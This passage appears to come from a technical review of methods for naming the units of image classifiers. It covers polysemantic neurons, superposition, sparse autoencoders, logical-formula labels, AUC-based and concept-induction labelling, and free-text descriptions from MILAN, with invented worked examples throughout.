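| 66 | sheep (0.21), horse (0.21), cow (0.20) |
| 206 | viaduct (0.17), aqueduct (0.15) |
| 248 | labyrinth (0.28), swirly (0.18), bicycle (0.18), steering wheel (0.15), paisley (0.15) |

A rule that keeps only the highest-scoring concept would label filter 248 "labyrinth". If that filter raised the bicycle score, the explanation would be "this is a bicycle because it has a labyrinth". Fong and Vedaldi think the filter responds to circular, swirly patterns, for which there is no obvious everyday word. Similarly, filter 66 seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal. On this reading, each filter does stand for a single concept, but the vocabulary lacks a label for it.

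In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) searched directly for groups of neurons. They scored how much each neuron contributes to recognising a concept, for concepts ranging from specific ones like "dog" to broader ones like "animal". They found groups of neurons that jointly contribute to one concept, as well as single neurons that contribute to several.

If a group of units detects wheels together, "because it has two wheels" can be a true explanation of the network's classification even though "wheel" isn't an accurate label for any single unit. But the explanation then has to add up the contributions of the whole group. An explanation that lists only the three or four strongest units could leave wheels out, because no unit in the group contributes much by itself.

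### Polysemantic units and superposition

The things that activate filter 248 look alike, but some units, called polysemantic, respond to things with no obvious likeness. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions other neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice.

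The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. With more features than units, some units must take part in several. A small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has four units, A to D, and has to represent six concepts. Each concept activates a different pair of units:

| Concept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
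| Wheels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat faces | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Windows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Books | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit is now polysemantic. Unit A, for example, responds to wheels, cat faces and windows. A unit in the next layer can still detect wheels by computing (A + B − C − D)/2 and replacing negative results with zero. The result is 1 for wheels and 0 for each of the other five concepts.

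The units' values can become ambiguous when two concepts occur at the same position. Wheels with books, cat faces with water, and windows with grass each set all four units to 1, so no later layer can distinguish these combinations. Superposition therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of many things in photographs.

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. In the rotated AlexNet, every unit is a mixture, but the layer still represents exactly the same features in the same 256 dimensions. Choosing better axes is enough to separate the features in a rotated layer, while separating features in superposition takes more directions than the layer has units.

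A polysemantic unit is hard to use in an explanation. If the program labels unit A "wheel", the label is wrong whenever a cat's face or a window activates the unit. Listing all three concepts would be more accurate, but the reader still couldn't tell from the explanation which one was in the photograph.

### Sparse autoencoders as a source of new units

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activations $f$ and computes a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which should be zero for any given input. From $z$ it then rebuilds the original activations:

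$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W f + b), \qquad \hat f = b' + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_j$ is the strength of that direction in the current input. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce both the reconstruction error $\|f - \hat f\|^2$ and the sum of the $z_j$. The penalty on the sum leads the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few directions.

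The entries of $z$ are the new units, which researchers usually call features. In the invented layer above, an ideal autoencoder would have six features, one for each row of the table, and its wheel feature would compute (A + B − C − D)/2. The autoencoder could not separate the three ambiguous pairs either, because the layer has lost the information needed to tell them apart.

A feature has an activation map like any other unit, so the naming methods apply to it unchanged, as do tests of whether a name is right. It can also stand in for a unit in the class score. If a classifier pools its last layer and takes a weighted sum, with $w^c$ as the list of weights for class $c$, then feature $j$ adds

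$$(w^c \cdot d_j) \sum_{x,y} z_j(x,y)$$

to the score. The terms for all the features, plus a constant from $b'$, add up to the class score except for a remainder, which comes from the rebuilding error. An explanation in terms of features should report that remainder, because nobody has named what is in it.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. It found curve detectors for orientations that had seemed to be missing when researchers examined neurons one by one. It also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

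Results on more recent vision models are mixed. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on models such as CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. The autoencoders' features were considerably more consistent in meaning than the models' own neurons, by a measure that the researchers tested against people's judgements. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that two ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can produce sharply different features. This is a serious weakness because the same classifier's decision could then be explained by "two wheels" with one autoencoder and by something else with another.

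Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which the usual statistics found signs of social emotion. A set of features with sensible names is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network has learned those concepts. A stronger test would be to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the classifier and see whether the names are worse.

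### The 2026 return to single neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that using autoencoders had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier helped make the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 famous. The essay's main claim, presented as a working hypothesis, is that researchers misread the classic examples of such neurons, and that better tools show most neurons have one main job.

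The neuron for cats and cars is the leading case. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. Another famous case was a car feature that seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera.

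Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, which is when superposition should appear. Leiphone describes an experiment that cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons became broader rather than mixing unrelated things, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles. Leiphone adds that the features Cammarata obtained from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results on CLIP, though the networks and the measures differ.

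Cammarata and others found almost no neurons that they could interpret in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same training data and network size, Cammarata rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

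The news site Newsroom America (2026) reported that other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, which was the point of *Net2Vec*.

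Of the 2026 work, the essay is the most relevant to image classifiers because much of it is about them. But the 99% figure is for the redesigned network. Someone explaining an existing classifier has to work with the neurons it already has, and Cammarata agrees that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers.

A neuron with one job may still not match one everyday word. If Cammarata is right about the V-shape detector, naming the neuron either "cat" or "car" is wrong, and the accurate explanation would be "this is a car partly because it has a V shape". Similarly, a small bicycle classifier might have one neuron for all rings and curves. It would respond reliably to wheels, but "because it has two wheels" would be too specific an explanation, since the neuron doesn't distinguish wheels from other rings and curves.

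### What the language-model results add

Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models, where "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in an MLP, the part of each layer that processes one word or word fragment at a time. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A convolutional unit that replaces negative totals with zero has only the positive pole. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a language model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

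In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common.

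This finding only partly carries over to image classifiers. A unit in the last layer of a pooling classifier has fixed weights, so it always changes the class scores in the same proportions. Judged by its output, such a unit has one function almost by definition, for instance "raises bicycle and lowers dog". But the bicycle sentence is about what is in the photograph. If wheels and dinner plates both activate the unit, its effect on the score is the same for each, but "because it has two wheels" is true of only one of them. Shone and Dunlap could set aside what activates a unit, but an explanation of this kind has to identify it correctly.

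In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers say that some are genuinely polysemantic. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they examined to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

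A similar result for image classifiers would be very useful, because Network Dissection names a unit from its strongest activations, and that name is safer if the weak ones hardly matter. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 language models the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token (a word or part of one) and the largest 21.5%. Language models alone vary this much, so we cannot assume that Tigges and colleagues' figure holds for a convolutional network.

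The language-model work applies most directly to vision transformers, which have the same kind of MLP neurons. They also have a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that a typical transformer compresses extra features into the residual stream but not into its MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If the same is true of vision transformers, an MLP neuron is a better candidate for a single name than a channel of the residual stream. But a vision transformer computes its class scores from the residual stream, so the units that are easiest to name would affect those scores only indirectly.

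## Labels built from several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi found that filter 66 in AlexNet matched sheep, horses and cows about equally well. Network Dissection would label it with one concept, "sheep" or "horse", although "sheep or horse or cow" is clearly better. A label with several parts can still come from a stated vocabulary, so a program can search for it and score it.

### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

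*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single words to logical formulas. The formulas use AND, OR and NOT to combine atomic concepts, which are the words that Broden provides. These operators combine the concepts' outlines pixel by pixel. For example, "water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, "water AND blue" covers only the pixels with both, and "NOT blue" covers everything that isn't blue. Like a single word, a formula picks out a set of pixels, so the program can compute its IoU with a unit's mask in the same way.

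They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, using 1,105 concepts. That vocabulary allows about 2.4 million formulas of just two concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, and billions with three. Since the program can't score them all, it uses a beam search, which keeps only a short list of promising formulas at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
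2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in the vocabulary, score the results, and keep the ten best.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the one with the highest IoU.

For unit 483, this search produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The invented wheel unit shows how a formula can beat a word. Its mask covers 4,000 pixels, outlined wheels cover 10,000, and 2,000 belong to both, for an IoU of 0.167. Suppose someone now adds outlined plates to the probe dataset. They cover 3,000 pixels, none of them on wheels, and 800 of these lie in the mask. "Plate" alone scores 800/6,200 ≈ 0.129, so the best single word is still "wheel". But

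$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{wheel OR plate}} = \frac{2{,}000 + 800}{4{,}000 + 13{,}000 - 2{,}800} = \frac{2{,}800}{14{,}200} \approx 0.197$$

The formula shows that plates can also activate the unit. To explain a particular photograph, someone would still have to find out which of the two it contains.

In the real network, the average best IoU rose from 0.059 for single words to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and hardly rose after that. For example, the best single word for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17. It included bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields and railings. A person has to work out the natural label, "sports field", from this list.

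Formulas also distinguish units that share a one-word label. When each label was a single word, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 "house". Only 42% of these labels belonged to a single unit, compared with 97% of labels built from up to three concepts.

### Does a longer formula describe the unit or just fit the data?

The rise in IoU proves little by itself. The best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single concept, because single concepts are among the candidates.

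It is also easy for an extra concept to raise the score. Let $I$ be the number of pixels in the intersection and $U$ the number in the union. Adding "OR $c$" brings in $a$ new pixels inside the mask and $b$ outside it, so the score becomes $(I + a)/(U + b)$. This is an improvement whenever

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At a typical IoU of 0.06, a concept helps if it adds more than six pixels inside the mask for every hundred outside. With 1,105 concepts, many of them rare, some will meet this threshold by chance. For example, a unit for pale walls might fire in the only three photographs with a bidet. Mu and Andreas chose and scored the formulas on the same images, so these chance matches count as improvements. Scoring the finished formulas on new images would have shown how much of the gain was due to chance.

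There is some evidence that much of it was. Concepts that get in by luck have no reason to be related to each other, and eight kinds of sports ground in one formula can hardly be a coincidence (the exclusion of railings could be). Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

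| What the unit detects | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something general, with related words in the formula | 50 | towers, bathrooms |
| Something general, with apparently unrelated words | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

The network was also somewhat more accurate on images that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). The correlation grew with formula length, which suggests that the extra concepts were not only noise.

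The cradle formula, though, can mislead readers. According to Mu and Andreas, the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula fits the unit reasonably well on the probe images, but a reader given the explanation "because it has a cradle, a bus or a fire escape" would not think of rails.

### Editing pictures to match a formula

If a formula describes a unit well, it should help someone predict how the network will classify a new picture. The units that Mu and Andreas labelled feed directly into the class scores, so the weights show which units favour which class. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight for some class and a suspicious formula, then edited photographs by hand to match or break the formula. They call the results copy-paste examples.

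One of the units that contribute most to the class "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". A main contributor to "clean room", meaning a dust-free laboratory, also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". If the pasted object was too small, the prediction usually stayed the same. Larger igloos changed it quite reliably, while a similar edit to a picture of a street produced "fire escape" less reliably.

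Probably no one would have thought of the igloo without the formula. But these are selected successes, and Mu and Andreas don't report how often such edits fail. An edit also affects many units at once. The grotto error appeared in several other networks trained on the same scenes. Those networks don't contain this unit, so the formula helped find a real bias but didn't show that the unit caused it. The igloo error was specific to the ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

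### A formula for each range of activation

All these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, but weaker activations can also contribute to a class score. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore gave each unit five labels. They used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to sort a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they made a mask of the pixels whose activations fall within it and used a beam search to find the best formula of up to three concepts.

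The original search took over an hour per unit, so running it five times was impractical. La Rosa and colleagues sped it up by computing an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU from quantities that are quick to compute. For "wheel OR plate", the overlap with the mask can't exceed the sum of the two separate overlaps (2,000 + 800) or the size of the mask (4,000). Rectangles drawn around the outlines limit how much wheels and plates could overlap each other, which gives a minimum for the area they cover together. If the estimate is worse than every score on the current short list, the program skips the formula. The true score is never higher than the estimate, so the program never skips a formula that would have made the list. The average number of formulas that needed a full calculation fell from 39,656 per unit to 129, and the time fell to under two minutes.

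The beam search can miss the best formula because it drops concepts that score poorly alone but would combine well. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) also includes a beam search that ranks formulas by estimated IoU and stops once the estimates fall below the scores on the short list.

The five ranges gave very different results in a ResNet-18:

| Range of activations | Average IoU | Units with an uninformative label |
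|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The uninformative labels are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues identified them by running the same search on untrained networks, where every range received a label of this kind. They use the term "default labels" for those the search returns when activations are random.

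The labels with the highest IoU are the least informative because large regions overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of the pixels overlap on about 16% of them and together cover 64%, for an IoU of 0.25. Two that each cover 0.5% would score only about 0.0025. An IoU therefore means little unless we know what a random mask of the same size would score, and an untrained network is a good way to estimate that.

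In the activation ranges above those with default labels, many units became more specific as the activation rose. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weak activations often covered the surroundings of the object that caused the strong ones. Other units responded to different subjects in different ranges, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks for unit 368. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels of all five ranges were related. By this criterion about 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the top activation range. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which concepts are related.

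For the bicycle sentence, it would be enough to use the label for the range that the unit's activation fell in on the photograph. If a unit is labelled "wheel" in its top range and "black OR grey" in its lowest, the sentence shouldn't mention wheels because of a weak activation.

### Weighted sums of concepts

Five ranges with three concepts each make up to 15 concepts for one unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, consider this too hard to read and propose a single weighted sum instead. The label is also a prediction of how active the unit will be on image $x$:

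$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image, and $w_i$ is its weight.

They first measured how much the strongest activations matter by switching off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and recording how the network's accuracy and error changed on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. A name based on the top images therefore describes a small part of what a unit does overall. This matters less when explaining a photograph that strongly activates the unit, since the name only has to be right for that kind of image.

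To build a label, Oikarinen and Weng need the probability of every concept in every probe image. These probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a vision-language model whose scores they adjust to behave like probabilities. They average the unit's activation map into one number per image and find weights that predict this number, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A second search then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would improve the prediction too little. They fit the weights on 70% of the images and keep 20% for the final test, so a concept that fits by luck does not improve the test result.

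The label for unit 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The unit also responds to dogs, but more weakly, and methods that use only the images that activate it most miss this response.

A label written as a weighted sum of concepts suits class scores that are also weighted sums. Suppose the label of the invented wheel unit is 3 × wheel + 1.5 × plate, and the unit's weight in the bicycle score is 2. For a photograph with a wheel probability of 0.95 and a plate probability of 0.02, the predicted activation is 2.85 + 0.03 = 2.88. The unit's predicted contribution to the bicycle score is then 2 × 2.88 = 5.76, of which 5.70 comes from the wheel concept.

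But this divides up the predicted activation, which may be a poor match for the real one. On the held-back images, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the ResNet-50 units' real activations, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's single words. A prediction with a correlation of 0.38 explains roughly 14% of the variation. The method also ignores where in the image the unit was active, so it can't distinguish a unit that responds to wheels from one that responds to the road under them.

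### Ranking images instead of matching regions

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, use logical formulas but replace IoU with a ranking score. Their method, INVERT, asks how often an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. If $n_1$ images contain the concept and $n_0$ don't, the score is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the unit more}}{n_0 \, n_1}$$

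The name AUC, short for "area under the curve", comes from another way of computing the same number. Suppose two images with wheels have activations of 3 and 1, and three images without wheels have activations of 0, 0.5 and 2. The image with wheels has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and an unrelated concept scores about 0.5 however common it is, so AUC avoids the problem of large regions overlapping by chance.

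The method needs only a list of what each image contains, with no outlines, so it also works for units without an activation map. The score also comes with a significance test, which gives the probability of a ranking at least this good if the unit and the concept were unrelated. The test is too lenient if it treats the formula as fixed in advance, because the search picked that formula as the best of many.

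Bykov and colleagues found that very narrow labels usually scored highest. Their ImageNet probe dataset has 50,000 images, with 50 in each class, and a single class often scored higher than any broader concept. When they required each label to cover a minimum share of the images, the labels became more general but scored lower. Longer formulas recovered some of the lost score.

They tested the method on a classifier's output units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. INVERT recovered the right class for 73.2% of these units in a ResNet-18, 82.2% in GoogLeNet and 86.9% in a DenseNet, while Network Dissection recovered about 19% in each. The comparison favours INVERT because training makes these units rank images of their class above others, and because Network Dissection had to use masks made from boxes drawn around the objects. The two methods were nearly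 equal on two networks trained to outline objects.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

INVERT's labels still depend on the vocabulary. It labelled one unit in a network trained on ImageNet "African chameleon". Some ImageNet pictures carry Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues added 50 pictures with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the probe images. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. In a ResNet-18, a unit with the same label had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton". For a watermarked picture, "This is a carton because it has Chinese text" is probably a partly faithful explanation, though a strange one, and INVERT could not have produced it with the original vocabulary.

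A hierarchy of concepts can supply more words with little extra work. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu, 2023) linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database that records, for example, that cats and dogs are animals. Merging the outlines of cats, dogs and other animals gives an outline for "animal" without anyone drawing a new one, and the list of objects grows from 672 to 1,177. For a unit like filter 66, a single broader word might replace the list of sheep, horses and cows.

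Massidda and Bacciu also suggest scoring a concept by the share of its pixels that fall in the mask. This reveals the lesser concepts of a polysemantic unit. The invented wheel unit covers 20% of the wheel pixels but 27% of the plate pixels, so plates would rank first. However, the score doesn't account for what else activates the unit.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lets the user write the list of concepts. CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary words, then outlines each concept in the images, and the search finds a formula for each of the five activation ranges as before. Someone studying a bicycle classifier could ask for spokes, handlebars and saddles without outlining any by hand.

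CAT-Seg's outlines worked about as well as human ones. For a scene classifier, the average IoU in the top range was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. But the two versions shared only 56% of their labels in the highest range, which matters most for naming, compared with 91% in the second-lowest. Some of the differing labels were nearly synonyms, such as "cdplayer" and "videoplayer". Others were errors by CAT-Seg, which often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

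The advantage is clearest when no dataset with human-drawn outlines suits the classifier. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled a network that identifies bird species, first with human outlines of ordinary scenes and then with CAT-Seg's outlines of bird pictures. The scene outlines produced labels such as "pool table" and "car". In a study with 100 participants, the average relevance rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.51 for the scene labels and 4.30 for the CAT-Seg labels. A third version, whose segmentation model was limited to a fixed list of everyday objects, scored higher than both on whether the concepts appeared in the pictures. However, its labels were often just "bird", which is correct for every picture but doesn't help explain how the network tells species apart.

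Users can also revise the concept list after seeing the results. Unit 1 of the scene classifier had a label made of terms such as "trade name" and "brand". The images seemed to show shops and shop windows, and when La Rosa and Gilpin added these words, the search selected them and the IoU rose. They argue that this is safe because the search discards any suggestion that fits worse than the existing concepts. That protects against clearly wrong words, but a longer list also makes it more likely that some label will match by chance, so revised labels need testing on new images too.

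### Concept Induction

*Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called Concept Induction to neurons. The method has the largest vocabulary, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, and uses a logical reasoner to choose among them.

Dalal and colleagues trained a ResNet50V2 to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers, with 86% accuracy on validation images. They then labelled the 64 units of a layer near the output, in four steps:

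1. Show the network 1,370 images whose objects people have listed, and record each unit's activation.
2. Call an image positive for a unit if the activation is at least 80% of the unit's maximum, and negative if it is at most 20%. Ignore the rest.
3. Link the listed objects to the hierarchy, and have the reasoner propose a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive images and excludes the negative ones.
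4. Search Google Images for the proposed label, and see whether the new pictures activate the unit.

The reasoner ranks its proposals by coverage, the share of images that a label classifies correctly:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{positives that fit the label} + \text{negatives that don't}}{\text{all positives and negatives}}$$

For unit 1, the reasoner proposed the label "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. Of 186 new crosswalk pictures, 165 (88.7%) activated the unit, compared with 28.9% of the pictures collected for other labels. Dalal and colleagues confirm a label if at least 80% of its pictures activate the unit (any activation above zero seems to count). They kept another 47 crosswalk pictures for a final statistical test, and 43 of those also activated the unit.

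They confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 units. Fourteen of the others never activated. In the final test, 19 of the 20 confirmed units responded significantly more to pictures that matched their labels than to other pictures. The exception was a unit labelled "building", which was activated by 81% of building pictures and 73% of the others.

The unconfirmed labels are the best evidence in this literature that fitting the probe data isn't enough. Every proposed label had a coverage of at least 0.96. The label for unit 60, "paper_towels, jar", scored 0.999, yet none of the new pictures of paper towels and jars activated the unit. High coverage is easy to achieve when positives are rare. With five positive and 995 negative images, a label that fits no image would score 0.995.

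The 80% rule for confirming labels also has a gap, because it ignores how often a unit responds to unrelated pictures. Unit 43 passed as a detector of central reservations, the strips that divide two carriageways, because 95.5% of pictures of them activated it, but 85% of unrelated pictures did too. Counting only strong activations helps a great deal, since just 2.9% of unrelated pictures activated unit 43 above 60% of its maximum.

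Dalal and colleagues turn such percentages into error margins for new images. For a unit labelled "buffet", 12.4% of pictures without a buffet exceeded a fifth of the maximum activation, and they conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This doesn't follow, because the share of detections that are wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, then out of 1,000 pictures about 123 without a buffet would pass the threshold, along with at most ten that have one, so over 90% of the detections would be wrong. This share is the relevant error rate for an explanation, which starts from an active unit and names what is in the picture.

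The study also compared two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a vision-language model to match images to common English words, produced confirmed labels for eight units. GPT-4, a language model that received only the lists of objects in the positive and negative images, produced confirmed labels for 27. For unit 39, the reasoner's label, "side_rail", was not confirmed, but GPT-4's label, "Bicycle", was confirmed. The unit was activated by 83% of bicycle pictures and 46% of other pictures.

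People also tend to prefer GPT-4's wording. In a related experiment on describing the difference between two sets of images, participants chose GPT-4's concepts over the reasoner's 63% of the time, though they preferred human descriptions to both. The Wikipedia hierarchy includes some odd words, such as "crapper" and "flusher".

Of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels, 25 name scenes or settings, such as "Living Room" and "Street Scene", and the other two are "Bicycle" and "Toilet Brush". In a scene classifier, scene labels largely repeat the classes, so they don't explain why an image was classified as, for example, a living room. The reasoner's confirmed labels mostly name things one could point to, such as a crosswalk, a shower stall or an open fireplace, so they can serve as reasons for a classification.

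## Labels written in free text

Almost all the automatic labels described so far come from a list prepared in advance, and most of the methods also need every concept on the list outlined in photographs. Models trained on images and text together can avoid both requirements by describing the images that activate a unit, or by scoring how well any phrase fits them. A unit that detects vertical rails therefore no longer has to be labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". But the label now depends on this second model as well as the classifier, and the second model can misdescribe an image or be biased towards certain phrases.

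### Mutual information as a score for labels

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model to write descriptions of units. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 probe images that activate a unit most and highlights the regions where the unit's activation is above its 99th percentile. A captioning model then produces a phrase describing what the highlighted regions of all 15 images have in common. For example, one unit in a scene classifier fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone, and MILAN labeled it "grass around animals", which no single word in Broden expresses.

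Existing caption collections describe whole scenes in single pictures, so the researchers gathered their own training data. They took about 20,000 units from seven vision models. For each unit, they showed the highlighted regions to three Mechanical Turk workers, who described what the regions had in common.

From these 60,000 descriptions, the captioning model learned to estimate $P(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The likeliest phrase is often true but too general. People described one AlexNet unit as responding to text, for example, when it responds specifically to text on screens. MILAN corrects for this by subtracting a second term, which measures how common the phrase is for units in general:

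$$\mathrm{PMI}(d; E) = \log P(d \mid E) - \log P(d)$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the phrase is given the regions than without them. A small language model trained on the same descriptions, without the images, provides $P(d)$.

The probabilities below for the wheel unit are invented, and the logarithms are natural. The last column multiplies the second term by one fifth.

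| Phrase | $P(d \mid E)$ | $P(d)$ | PMI | With weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| bicycle wheel | 0.08 | 0.001 | 4.38 | −1.14 |
| rusty penny-farthing wheel | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 6.21 | −4.84 |

The captioning model alone would produce the label "object". But people use that word for many kinds of units, so the regions make it only twice as likely, while they make "bicycle wheel" 80 times as likely. The third row shows that the full formula can reward a phrase for being rare even if it hardly fits. Hernandez and colleagues found that the full formula also produced clumsy phrases, because it penalises common words such as "the". They therefore use the weight of 0.2 and apply the score only to 50 phrases that the captioning model already gives a high probability.

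MILAN makes mistakes, especially with things that were missing from its training data. It labelled a unit for brass instruments "noodle dishes". Some of its labels are vague, such as "similar color patterns", and others describe what surrounds the highlighted regions. Its label for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

### Deleting the units that respond to text

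One way to test labels is to act on them. Hernandez and colleagues built a classifier with a known flaw. They used ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the images. The test images had a random class name there, which was usually wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 58.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 69.9% without misleading text.

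They then used MILAN to label 1,024 of the network's units, and 300 of the labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". They switched off each of these 300 units in turn to measure how much this hurt performance on images without misleading text, then deleted the units one after another, starting with those whose removal hurt least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 percentage points. When they ignored the labels and ranked all the units in the same way, the deletions raised accuracy by less than one point.

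So the labels did help to find units involved in the flaw. The 4.9-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting units. When they didn't use those images, the gain was 3.1 points. The experiment also tests the labels only as a group, so the result would have been much the same if a few of the 13 units responded to something other than text.

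Labels in free text also let researchers search a network by keyword. Hernandez and colleagues looked for words such as "face" and "nose" in the labels of 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, and checked the results by hand. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in networks of the same designs trained on ordinary ImageNet. Some of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, categories that a general list of concepts is likely to leave out.

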